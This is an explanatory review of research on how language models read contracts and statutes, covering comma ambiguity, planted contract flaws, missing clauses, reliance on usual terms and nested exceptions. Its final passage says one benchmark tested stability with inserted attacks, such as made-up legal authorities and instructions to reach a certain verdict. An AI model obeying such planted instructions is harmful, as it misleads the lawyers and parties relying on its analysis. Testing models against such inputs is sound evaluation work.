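No published experiment appears to have tested whether models respond to a comma that decides a legal question. The closest work uses sentences that mislead the reader because a comma is missing: "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Many people finish the sentence believing that the man hunted the deer. A comma after "hunted" would prevent this.

In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and models sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked, "Did the man hunt the deer?" The sentence doesn't say that he did, so the researchers counted "no" as correct. People, who saw the words one at a time, got 37% of such questions right. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%. Models generally did better when the researchers reversed the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while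 the man hunted") or when the mistaken reading was implausible, as when a child replaced the deer. The study didn't test the sentences with a comma after the first clause, so it shows that models can misread a sentence without the comma but not that adding it would prevent the misreading.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) does add it, using a design much like one in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020). The design needs four versions of a sentence, because a comma might affect a model simply by being there. In this illustration, "slept" is a verb that cannot take an object:

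| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran | While the man hunted, the deer ran |
| Verb that cannot | While the man slept the deer ran | While the man slept, the deer ran |

The comma resolves an ambiguity in the first row but not in the second, where "sleep" cannot take "deer" as its object. Subtracting the comma's effect in the second row from its effect in the first leaves the part that comes from changing the grammar. The 2026 paper uses this calculation to look for traces of the mistaken reading inside models, with 93 groups of sentences in its main set and 48 more held back for checking. It measures probabilities and internal preferences, not answers to questions about who did what.

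Other research on punctuation has even less to do with contracts. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) examined periods and question marks. It found that at some stages of GPT-2, a 2019 model, the question mark alone carried enough information for good performance.

A comma after "hunted" marks the end of a clause, and all competent readers agree on that. The commas at issue in the Maine and Facebook cases serve other functions, so a model could parse the sentence about the deer perfectly and still be unable to interpret "packing for shipment, or distribution".

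## Do models find altered clauses in a contract?

*LexFlip* gave each checker both the original sentence and the edited one, so the checker didn't have to locate the edit. A lawyer reviewing a long contract has to find the altered sentence first, often without an earlier draft. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on this harder task, using about 7,500 altered versions of real contracts.

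### How the researchers altered the contracts

The originals came from two public collections: CUAD, with about 510 commercial contracts, and ContractNLI, with about 600, mostly non-disclosure agreements. Each altered version contains about three planted flaws, all of the same kind. There are five kinds:

- **Ambiguity:** An employer no longer has to provide "necessary" accommodations for disabled staff, only those "deemed appropriate".
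- **Inconsistency:** One section allows 45 days to pay an invoice, and another charges late fees after 30.
- **Omission:** A clause loses words that another clause or a law requires.
- **Misaligned terminology:** The contract uses several terms interchangeably without defining them, or gives a legal term a meaning that the law does not.
- **Structural flaw:** A disclosure required by law appears in an unrelated section.

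Each of the five kinds of flaw has two variants, for a total of ten. An *in-text* flaw conflicts with another part of the contract, and a *legal* flaw conflicts with U.S. law.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the alterations. Its prompt assigned it a role, such as senior compliance officer, and required five or six changes per contract, each with an explanation. For a legal flaw, it also had to cite the law and link to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each change with the clause or law it was meant to contradict, and discarded any that did not seem to contradict it clearly.

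One legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but the three people who judged individual changes were language-processing researchers, not lawyers. They approved 98.6% of the changes and almost always agreed with each other. However, they saw the model's explanation of each flaw before deciding whether it was one, which makes their approval weaker evidence. It is also unclear how many changes they judged. The paper reports 13,275, or 25% of the data, but that is about 55% of the published total of 23,955.

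### Why high recall can mean nothing

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In the first task, a model had to answer only yes or no when asked whether a contract contained any discrepancy. *Recall* is the share of altered contracts for which the model answered yes. *Precision* is the share of its yes answers that were about altered contracts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash looks impressive on recall alone. On CUAD contracts with legal ambiguities, its recall was 91.8%. But its precision was 48.7%, and only 48.1% of its answers were correct. If half the contracts were unaltered, these figures reveal how often it raised a false alarm:

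accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

0.481 = (0.918 + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

The false-alarm rate is therefore 0.956. With 100 contracts of each type, the answers would look like this:

| | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered contracts | 92 | 8 |
| 100 unaltered contracts | 96 | 4 |

The model answered yes for nearly every contract, and its answers did not indicate which contracts had been altered. It is safe to assume an even split between altered and unaltered contracts here, because the three published figures are consistent only if about 49% were altered.

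Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first on this task because it had the highest F1, which combines precision and recall. On a set split evenly between yes and no answers, a program that always answers yes has an F1 of 67. No model scored above 65.4 on any group of CUAD contracts.

The paper also reports lower F1 scores on the ContractNLI documents and concludes that they are harder. But the published figures imply that only about a third of those documents were altered, and that alone lowers the always-yes program's F1 from 67 to 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell by about as much.

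Two of the other models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, did worse than guessing. By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini flagged 48% of the altered contracts with legal ambiguities and 82% of the unaltered ones. Llama flagged 69% and 89%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 77% and 74%. A model that missed every planted flaw should flag both groups about equally often, so the gaps for GPT-4o-mini and Llama suggest that the two groups also differed in some other way, such as formatting, or that something went wrong in the scoring.

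A model that answers "yes" about an unaltered contract may also be correct, because real contracts contain mistakes that no researcher planted. The paper cites a lawsuit over a contract that gave one side "fifteen (30)" days to fix a problem. The test counts "no" as the right answer for every original, although nobody reports having checked the originals for flaws.

It is also unclear whether the models received both versions of a contract at once. According to the paper's description of this task, they received "both the original and perturbed documents", which could mean a side-by-side comparison. But the published prompt has room for one document, and the question is whether "this document" contains a discrepancy. Most likely, each model received originals and altered versions one at a time. The scoring fits this reading, since "no" could never be correct if every question included an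 altered contract. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a reviewer with both drafts would perform.

### Finding the flaw and naming the law

In the second task, models had to classify a flaw as in-text or legal. The paper describes three possible answers, including "no contradiction", but the prompt allowed only two, so guessing would be right about half the time. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama scored between 47% and 52%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the ContractNLI documents, scoring 59% to 73%.

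The third task is closest to a lawyer's work. A model had to list every flawed passage and explain what was wrong with it. It received credit for finding a planted flaw if its passage had at least one sentence in common with the altered text. The table averages the published results for the CUAD contracts when the prompt contained no worked example:

| Model | Omissions missed | Other flaws missed | Reported passages that matched no planted flaw |
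|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 54% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 80% |

Every model located fewer than half of the planted flaws in this task, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had flagged almost every contract in the first task. Omissions were harder to find than other flaws.

The columns for missed flaws and false reports in the paper's detailed table may be swapped. According to the paper's text, adding a worked example to the prompt helped models find more flaws but caused more false reports, while the table shows nearly the reverse. If the columns are swapped, all four models missed even more flaws than reported above.

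For legal flaws, the models also had to name the law that the contract broke. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 13.7%. Two models acting as judges gave the explanations average scores of 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5 for clarity, but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness.

The low score for naming laws is partly due to the answer key, because Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the laws as well as the alterations. In one published example, an advertiser needed a celebrity's written approval before using his name or image, but under the altered clause it only "should aim to obtain" approval. According to the answer key, this contradicts the federal law against false endorsement. That law forbids misleading the public about who endorses a product, but it doesn't stop a celebrity from agreeing to a looser approval process, so a lawyer could reasonably say that the clause breaks no law.

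### Decisive edits that leave no contradiction

In another published example, a drug company's promotion agreement defines a "Detail" as a type of sales presentation and excludes presentations at conventions. The altered definition includes them. This edit is decisive because the agreement uses the number of Details to calculate fees and minimum activity levels.

The test records the new definition as an in-text contradiction with a section that requires the promoter to keep records of each Detail. But the promoter can keep those records under either definition. The new definition contradicts the old one, which is no longer in the document. A model that reads only the altered contract and reports no conflict between the two sections may be right, although the test would count that as a miss.

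The same would be true of the plumber's theft policy. If someone changes "locked or parked in a garage" to "locked and parked in a garage", the new clause still makes sense, and no reader could tell from the policy alone that it used to cover more.

The test also poorly represents disputes about commas. The checking model and the human reviewers were both told to reject any contradiction that was subtle or open to interpretation. Adding a comma after "shipment" in the Maine overtime law would almost certainly have failed that standard. Some edits are small, such as one that changes a promise of good faith to a promise to "attempt" it, but many rewrite several phrases at once. A single edit to the celebrity clause removed the duty to get approval, the requirement that approval be in writing and the five-day deadline. A model that detects the rewritten clause might not have detected any one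 of those changes alone.

The test also lacks harmless rewrites of similar size, so it can't distinguish a model that recognizes a legal problem from one that reacts to awkward new wording. None of the four models was its developer's strongest when the paper came out in November 2025. The results are good evidence that a vendor's recall figure needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, but they are little help in predicting what the leading models of December 2026 would miss.

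### Finding text that is no longer there

A missing clause can cost more than a badly worded one. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a construction contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a $14.5 million liability, more than twenty times the contract fee.

Models can struggle to find deleted text even when they have the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of code changes. They gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

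Models found added lines far more easily than deleted ones. The three models retested with added lines scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. Part of that gap arose because the added lines were passages from Harry Potter. An extra exclusion in an insurance policy would stand out much less.

Fu and colleagues suggest that deletions are hard to notice because a model processes text by relating each token to the others, and a deleted line leaves no token behind. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is worrying for contracts, where a single deleted clause may be the only change. However, the study included no legal texts, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

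Ordinary file comparison would find every one of these deletions, but it marks nearly everything as changed when a contract expresses a template's terms in different words. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes an alternative in which software splits the template into key concepts and a model checks whether the contract entails each one. The process can then run in reverse to find anything the contract adds. This resembles the two-way entailment check that did well in *LexFlip*, and it replaces an open search for gaps with specific questions, such as "Does this contract waive consequential damages?"

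Some models are good at finding a clause when told what to look for. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models reported "no related clause" when the contract did contain one. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake about 1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.5%, while one small Qwen3 model did so more than 30% of the time. A low rate doesn't show that a model will notice when a clause is missing. It might supply the usual term from memory, since models in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) could often guess who should win a contract dispute without seeing the contract.

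### Models against lawyers

Lawyers also miss things, so a fair assessment of models needs a human comparison. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison from the legal software company Onit, used ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. Junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and six models checked whether each contract met a client's list of requirements, and had to point to the relevant text. The answer key was the majority view of senior lawyers.

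A November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the outsourced reviewers both had F1 scores of 0.87 for deciding whether the contracts met the requirements, and the junior lawyers had 0.86. The outsourced reviewers scored 0.77 for locating the relevant text, the best model 0.74 and the junior lawyers 0.67.

Those scores are close, but Martin and colleagues linked a significant share of the models' errors to misreading specific wording, while the senior lawyers paid close attention to subtle differences. A model can therefore match a junior lawyer overall and still be weak at the kind of reading that decides cases. The answer key was also open to dispute, since the senior lawyers agreed with each other less than the junior lawyers did.

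Later comparisons also suggest that the type of task matters. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared legal AI products with a group of lawyers. According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), the products did better at extracting data and answering questions about documents, while the lawyers did better at redlining (marking up a contract with changes), scoring 79.7%.

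LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a separate drafting test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reliable draft 73.3% of the time and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one draft in 30 tasks. Drafting a clause also doesn't require finding a change that the other side has made.

Most published comparisons of 2026 contract-review systems come from companies that sell them. Ivo calls its study independent, although it tested its own product. Three senior attorneys judged reviews by Ivo, by Claude for Word running Opus 4.6, and by a practicing lawyer at a large firm. Ivo reports that its product clearly beat Claude and was comparable to the lawyer.

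LegalOn had a language model choose the better of two contract reviews, one from LegalOn's product and one from a general-purpose model. The judge wasn't told which was which and compared each pair in both orders. But LegalOn explains that the general-purpose models had to apply all the guidelines to the full contract in a single pass. A law firm could get better reviews from the same models by asking about one provision at a time.

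Neither comparison measures how often a system misses an altered clause, because even the better of two reviews may have missed it. There appears to be no published independent test of 2026 contract-review systems on altered or missing clauses.

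## Do models read the unusual term or the usual one?

A model can get an unusual clause wrong because it has seen many ordinary ones. A license, for example, normally requires the owner's consent before the licensee can transfer its rights to someone else. Suppose one license drops that requirement, and a lawyer asks a model whether consent is needed. The model may say yes because licenses usually require it. That answer would be right about most other licenses, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

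This suspicion arises because models learn by predicting likely text. In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) argued that virtually every legal task differs from the prediction task that models train on. Mik's broader claim that models would remain unable to perform complex reasoning has not held up well. But a model that reasons well can still give more weight to typical wording than to the text it is given.

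### What would count as evidence?

A wrong answer about an unusual clause proves little by itself, because the clause may also be long or badly drafted. A minimal pair removes that problem. The plumber's "or" policy is no harder to read than the "and" policy, so if "and" is the usual wording, the model's answers about her van should look like this:

| If the model... | Usual "and" | Unusual "or" |
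|---|---|---|
| reads the clause | Not covered | Covered |
| answers from the usual clause | Not covered | Not covered |
| makes careless mistakes | Some errors | About as many errors |

Asking the model about the van without showing it any policy also helps, because the answer reveals what the model expects. The suspicion gains support if the model errs mostly on the "or" version and its errors match that expectation, especially if they become more common as the expectation gets stronger. It loses support if the model makes as many errors on the "and" version.

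A model that rejects every claim would also fail only under "or", so the test needs other pairs in which the usual wording favors the plumber.

### Guessing a hidden term

In *Generative Gap Filling*, published in August 2026, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman measured how much models can infer about a clause they cannot see. They took real contracts, hid a clause and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers then chose among four possible outcomes. The researchers knew what the clause said, so they could check the answers. Critics of their earlier work on interpreting contracts with AI had said such checking was impossible.

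The main experiment used three contracts from recent court files:

- **Artist:** A musician cancels a show after a fall. The hidden clause gives the booking agency its commission anyway, unless the agency was grossly negligent.
- **Contingency fee:** An injured worker hires a law firm and settles with the employer a day later, without consulting the firm. The hidden clause entitles the firm to its full fee.
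- **Bottles:** A tea company tells its supplier that it expects to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the supplier charge for bottles made in response to a forecast.

| Readers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 465 lay readers | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six models, 240 answers | 88% |

Claude Opus 4.6 got every answer right, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, got 70%. The lawyers' small lead over lay readers was not statistically significant.

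Lawyers did worse than lay readers on the bottles contract. Most of those who got it wrong thought the tea company had to pay only for bottles covered by a signed purchase order. Arbel and Hoffman call this a sensible guess and very likely the industry's usual rule. Experience can therefore lead people, too, to read the usual term into a contract.

Wrong guesses can come from the same document as well as from other contracts. A follow-up question was about what price the bottle supplier could charge. The hidden clause allowed either the current price or the cost of raw materials plus storage. Of the 84 model runs that had answered the first bottles question correctly, none got this one right, and 81 chose the contract price listed in section 1, probably because that number was conspicuous.

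### Reversed and missing contracts

The models might have been relying on the questions or on their general knowledge of contracts, so Arbel and Hoffman tried two variations. In the first, they used a model to help rewrite each contract to favor the other side, and kept the questions and answer options the same. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60%.

The models' predictions did move with the text, but it is unclear how far, because the researchers don't say which answers they counted as correct for the rewritten contracts:

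- If they kept the original answers, the share of predictions matching them fell from 88% to 60%, a shift of 28 percentage points.
- If they reversed the answers, at most 12% of the predictions could have matched the new ones before the rewrite, and 60% did afterward. That is a shift of at least 48 points.

Their comment that the models were "excessively obstinate" fits the first possibility, but their use of 60% as an estimate of accuracy for contracts "written against the grain" fits the second better.

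In the other variation, the models received only the contract's title and a note that the contract itself was missing because of a user error. They still chose the right outcome 68% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations and one-third to the wording of the particular contract. They don't show how they reached that estimate, but a simple calculation gives nearly the same split:

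share due to expectations = (accuracy without contract − chance) / (accuracy with contract − chance)

(68 − 25) / (88 − 25) = 43 / 63 = 0.68

The results behind this average differed sharply between contracts. Withholding the text did not reduce accuracy on the contingency fee or the bottles, where general expectations were enough, but it reduced accuracy on the artist's contract to barely above chance.

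### When the parties chose something unusual

The researchers then hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the U.S. securities regulator in 2026. The same six models predicted the outcome correctly 87% of the time. They did best on standardized documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on indemnification provisions (61%), which say who covers whose losses.

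The models can't simply have memorized these contracts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025, before 112 of the 119 were filed, and they did as well on those 112 as on the whole set.

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule. The number of clauses in each group below is an estimate based on the published percentages:

| Hidden clause | Clauses | Correct |
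|---|---|---|
| Follows the usual rule | About 97 | 93.6% |
| Reverses the usual rule | About 22 | 59.8% |

The unusual clauses made up less than a fifth of the set but accounted for more than half of the errors. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual rule. One clause, in a license, let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent.

All six models chose the same wrong answer on two of those five, and at least four of the six agreed on the other three. Checking one model's answer against another's therefore protects a lawyer less than it seems to, because both may answer as if the text contained the same usual term.

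Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. A program that always predicted the usual rule would have been right on about 97 of the 119 contracts, or 82%, and wrong on every unusual one. A vendor could report a similar score for a tool that never noticed a departure from standard terms.

Still, 59.8% is a good result for terms the models could not see, since predicting the usual rule would have scored close to zero. The models must have picked up clues that these deals were different. Some of those clues may have come from the questions, which a model wrote. In a separate set of 60 agreements, models given only the description of the dispute correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about who should win. Seeing the rest of the contract raised that to only 82%.

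Seeing the contract helped models more when the description was misleading. In a larger set of 145 agreements, the researchers picked out the disputes that models tended to get wrong without the contract. Accuracy on these rose from 26% to 49% when the models saw it. Reading the contract corrected many of their wrong expectations, but they still did no better than chance.

The split between usual and unusual clauses is uncertain. A model sorted them, and Arbel and Hoffman note that even experts might disagree about which clauses are unusual.

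### A visible term is a different test

None of these figures measure how often a model misreads an unusual term that is printed in the contract. Getting 60% of unusual terms right is a good result when the terms are missing, because the usual term is then a sensible guess. The same score would be dangerous in a tool reading terms that the contract states, since the usual term is then irrelevant.

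The results give some reason for optimism. If hints elsewhere in a contract can often lead a model to infer that the parties departed from the norm, a clause that states the departure outright should have a much stronger effect. A model that would guess the license requires consent may read the words "without the licensor's prior consent" correctly.

But models don't always follow the text they are given. Yang and Wang found that some models solved their own corrected version of an impossible problem. Yoon and colleagues found that the models they tested were more likely to ignore an added "not" when they had been confident of the original answer.

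The next step is to put the hidden clauses back and ask the same questions. If models then did as well on the unusual clauses as on the usual ones, that would be good evidence that they read the text. About 22 unusual clauses would be too few to settle this, because a model that misread one in twenty would make only about one mistake. But the experiment with hidden terms makes it easy to find more, since any clause that models confidently guess wrong when it is hidden is a good one to test when it is visible.

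### An early study of consumer contracts

In *Predicting Consumer Contracts*, Kolt (2022) put 200 yes-or-no questions about the terms of service of 20 popular websites to OpenAI's GPT-3. The model answered 77% correctly when it saw the relevant excerpt and 60.5% when it didn't, so it was using the contracts at least some of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 55%.

It did much worse on terms that favored consumers:

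| Type of term | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the company | 110 | 84% |
| Neutral | 45 | 78% |
| Favors the consumer | 45 | 60% |

Companies' lawyers write most terms of service, so a model trained on them might tend to give answers that favor the company. For example, GPT-3 was asked whether any exception might allow someone to copy a Disney product. Its answer was no, although the terms allowed copying with Disney's consent.

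This fits the suspected mechanism, but Kolt gives other possible explanations. The questions about consumer-friendly terms may have been harder, or the rest of the excerpt, which probably favored the company, may have influenced the answer. A consumer-friendly term also isn't necessarily unusual, since many companies promise not to charge customers without their agreement.

The study is also known for finding that GPT-3 was sensitive to how a question was worded but "surprisingly indifferent to variations in contractual language". The finding about question wording is well supported. When Kolt asked all 200 questions again in more formal, less readable language, accuracy fell from 77% to 68.5%.

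The study compared excerpts from different contracts and found no significant link between GPT-3's accuracy and an excerpt's length, readability or similarity to the question. But it never edited a contract, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 would have given the same answer if "may" had become "must". To compare the effects of question wording and contract wording fairly, the study would have had to change both. GPT-3 is also long out of date.

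### What altered puzzles add

Puzzles provide the clearest evidence that models can respond to a familiar version of a text instead of the one they are given. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) paired 158 simple Chinese text problems, mostly at elementary-school level, with versions that changed a small but crucial condition. The leading models of early 2025 often lost more than 60% in accuracy on the altered versions, and the paper attributes this loss to reciting familiar solutions.

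Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles come closer to meeting the standard of evidence set out above, because errors on them increased with familiarity.

Models probably read unusual wording more accurately in contracts than in riddles, because contract wording varies more. A famous riddle appears online many times in almost the same words, so a changed detail looks like a misquotation. With contracts, a model has seen many clauses that depart from the norm for good commercial reasons. But people are less likely to notice an unusual word on page 40 of a supply agreement than a changed detail in a well-known riddle.

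Models don't always favor a familiar original. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) took published logic puzzles that each had one solution and removed clues until several solutions were valid. Three small open models chose the original solution about as often as predicted by a forecast that didn't use that solution, whereas models reciting from memory should have favored it. The observed and predicted rates differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 points.

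This is weaker evidence against recitation than it may seem, because the models may never have seen the puzzles in training. The original solution also remained correct, so the experiment could not show whether a model would stick to a familiar answer that an edit had made wrong.

The three models did share habits, however. When compared two at a time on each puzzle, they had the same favorite solution in 119 of 144 comparisons. Only 33% of those matches were on the original solution, compared with about 42% expected from random choice. Models can therefore agree on an answer for reasons other than remembering the original text. Likewise, the models' agreement on the license that all six got wrong suggests a shared expectation, but it doesn't prove that the expectation came from standard licenses.

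## Do models apply a statute's conditions and exceptions as written?

Statutes and insurance policies often state a rule, make an exception to it and then limit the exception. Suppose the plumber's policy covers tools in her van on this condition: "The van must be locked, unless it is in a garage, unless the garage is shared."

The condition has the form "A is required unless B, unless C". The last part cancels the exception, so a van in a shared garage has to be locked after all. The policy pays if this is true:

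locked or (in a garage and not shared)

Deleting the words "unless the garage is shared" leaves a simpler test, "locked or in a garage". The deletion changes the result in one situation out of four:

| The van | Full clause | Last "unless" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, anywhere | Covered | Covered |
| Unlocked, on the street | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unlocked, in her own garage | Covered | Covered |
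| Unlocked, in a shared garage | Not covered | Covered |

A model that ignores the last exception gets three of the four rows right, so a test reveals the mistake only if it includes a question about a shared garage.

A reader also has to work out what each exception attaches to. Here, "shared" limits the exception for garages. If the clause ended "unless the van has an alarm", having an alarm would probably be another way to be covered.

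### An invented law for spacecraft crews

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on 225 scenarios with rules like these. Each model received the rules and a list of facts, and had to say whether a person qualified or a claim was covered. Two of the four sets of scenarios used real requirements for British citizenship. The other two used an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy. All three authors work for Aethis, whose rule engine competes with asking a language model directly. They published the scenarios and their code, so others can check the results.

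Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got full marks on the 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement for citizenship, which has several alternative routes but simpler exceptions. The spacecraft law was harder. It requires 500 flight hours and a license. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. An applicant therefore meets the requirement if this is true:

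(500 hours and a license) or (60 or over and not orbital) or 1,000 hours

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered all 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly, Sonnet 4.6 answered 62 and Opus 4.6 answered 61. Every mistake was a rejection of someone who qualified. These three applicants all qualified, and the last three columns show how many times out of three each model said so:

| Applicant | Reason for qualifying | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
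|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no license | 1,000 hours | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 22, 1,001 hours, no license, orbital | 1,000 hours | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Age 60, 999 hours, license, orbital | 500 hours and a license | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The 60-year-old meets the ordinary requirement and needs no exemption. Opus 4.6 may have ruled out the age exemption because the mission was orbital, without checking whether the 60-year-old needed it.

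The researchers asked Opus 4.6 about each of its seven failed scenarios ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. If each answer had a probability *p* of being right, the chance of 70 wrong answers would be (1 − *p*)^70, which is 5% when *p* is 4.2%. The model's true rate of correct answers on those scenarios was therefore probably below 4.2%. Asking several times and taking the majority answer would not have corrected these errors.

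### Different results under the same model name

About six weeks later, the researchers repeated some of the tests with the same prompt and model names:

| Model | Scenarios | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 58 of 58 |

Chance could explain the small changes for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it can't easily explain the improvement in Opus 4.6, which had been wrong so consistently in March. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies changed their models without announcing it.

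That is plausible, but the cause could also be a difference in the test software, which had produced false results before. An earlier version of the paper reported that GPT-5.3 got 27% of a small group of insurance scenarios right. The software had cut off some answers, and the corrected figure was 64%. The researchers also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 did badly with less reasoning. They had reported 7 correct answers out of 11, but the model got all 11 right in a new run, and no saved program reproduced the original result.

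Whatever the cause, a score from March would have been inaccurate for the tool a law firm was using in April, which is a reason to retest even when nobody has announced an update. GPT-5.3 could not be retested because OpenAI had retired the model name.

### A warning that lowered accuracy

In March, the researchers also tried to correct Opus 4.6 with a prompt instructing it to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants, including one with 499 flight hours. Its correct answers fell from 61 to 44. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 went from a perfect score to one error.

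The new prompt would have looked like an improvement if the test had included only qualified applicants. The experiment doesn't rule out that prompting can help, since the researchers systematically measured only one corrective prompt.

By April the strongest models were making no errors on the original insurance scenarios, so the researchers wrote 20 harder ones. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and the newer Opus 4.7 got 18.

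The three imperfect results included the same mistake, about damage that builders cause while reaching a defective part. Models from two companies treated this damage as covered by the policy, contrary to the answer key. The key could be wrong, because the lead author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the scenarios and no insurance professional checked them. However, the policy's own commentary describes the coverage gap that the scenario tests.

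Research from outside Aethis also finds that models struggle with nested exceptions. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,290 provisions from sources including Chinese law, U.S. tax law and the EU's data protection regulation. Models had to turn each provision into a tree showing which exception limits which rule. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse when an exception had its own exception, even when the researchers controlled for length. They were better at finding the words of an exception than at attaching it to the right rule.

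A model could make the same mistake with the plumber's clause by quoting "unless the garage is shared" but treating it as a separate exemption. But producing a correct tree in a special format is harder than deciding one claim, so the results don't measure how often models would decide claims wrongly.

### What a logic solver can check

A *logic solver* is a program that checks whether a set of formal conditions can all be true together. In Aethis's product, a language model translates the rules into such conditions in advance, and the solver applies them to the facts of each case. Once the plumber's clause is translated, the solver always gives the same answer about an unlocked van in a shared garage, even if that answer is wrong because the translation omitted the last "unless".

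The product agreed with the answer key on all 225 scenarios. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the key was based on the same formal rules the product was running.

Nine tasks from LegalBench are a fairer test because other researchers wrote them. A language model extracted the facts and the solver applied the rule. This raised accuracy at identifying hearsay from 76.6% to 90.4% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 83.0% to 86.2% with Opus 4.7. But the researchers testing the product had chosen hearsay and two other tasks because their rules suited it. On the six tasks they chose at random, the product's advantage over the two Claude models was small and not statistically significant.

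Much of the product's large lead over GPT-5.4 on those six tasks came from the prompt. On one of them, GPT-5.4 answered yes in 304 of 308 cases when the prompt contained worked examples. Removing the examples raised its accuracy on the half used for the comparison from 53.9% to 92.9%.

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-5.2 with a solver to identify the articles of Chinese criminal law that apply to a case. In their system, LexGuard, one copy of the model argues for the prosecution and another for the defense. Each extracts facts and proposes articles, and the solver rejects any article if its conditions aren't met or an exception blocks it.

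LexGuard, which uses a solver to check proposals from two competing copies of GPT-5.2, scored 79.0 on a 100-point measure of choosing the right offenses. Without the solver, it scored 61.0, lower than the 69.9 scored by a single copy of GPT-5.2.

But the paper's worked example shows that a solver can't catch invented facts. In the judgment given to the system, police had arrested a man for selling drugs. He had been through administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment before, but the text mentions no earlier conviction. The models' output nevertheless stated that he had previous convictions and had turned himself in. The solver took both claims as input and reasoned validly to the conclusion that he should receive a heavier punishment as a repeat offender.

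### Changing the facts instead of the law

Chen, Cai and colleagues also built a test around the distinction between sensitivity and stability. They wrote 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, with edits that are decisive in the *should-change* cases and harmless in the *should-not-change* cases. In the edited version of one bribery case, the suspect surrenders voluntarily, so Article 67 also applies.

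| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Should change: overall match with the correct articles | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Should change: "change alignment" | 74.3% | 83.5% |
| Should change: exactly the correct articles | 69.1% | 77.0% |
| Should not change: answer stayed the same | 5.7% | 26.0% |

The paper's formula for the change-alignment score is the share of should-change pairs in which the answer changes after the edit, even if the new answer is wrong. If the surrender should add Article 67 to the bribery articles, a model that switches from bribery to theft gets full credit. The appendix instead defines the score as an average score on cases whose correct answer changes, and it is unclear which definition produced the figures. The row for exactly the correct articles is safer evidence of sensitivity, although only paired scoring would also require the answer before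 the edit to be right.

The irrelevant text in this experiment was an attack, such as a made-up legal authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. The low stability figures therefore don't mean that GPT-5.2 changes its answer whenever someone rephrases a case.

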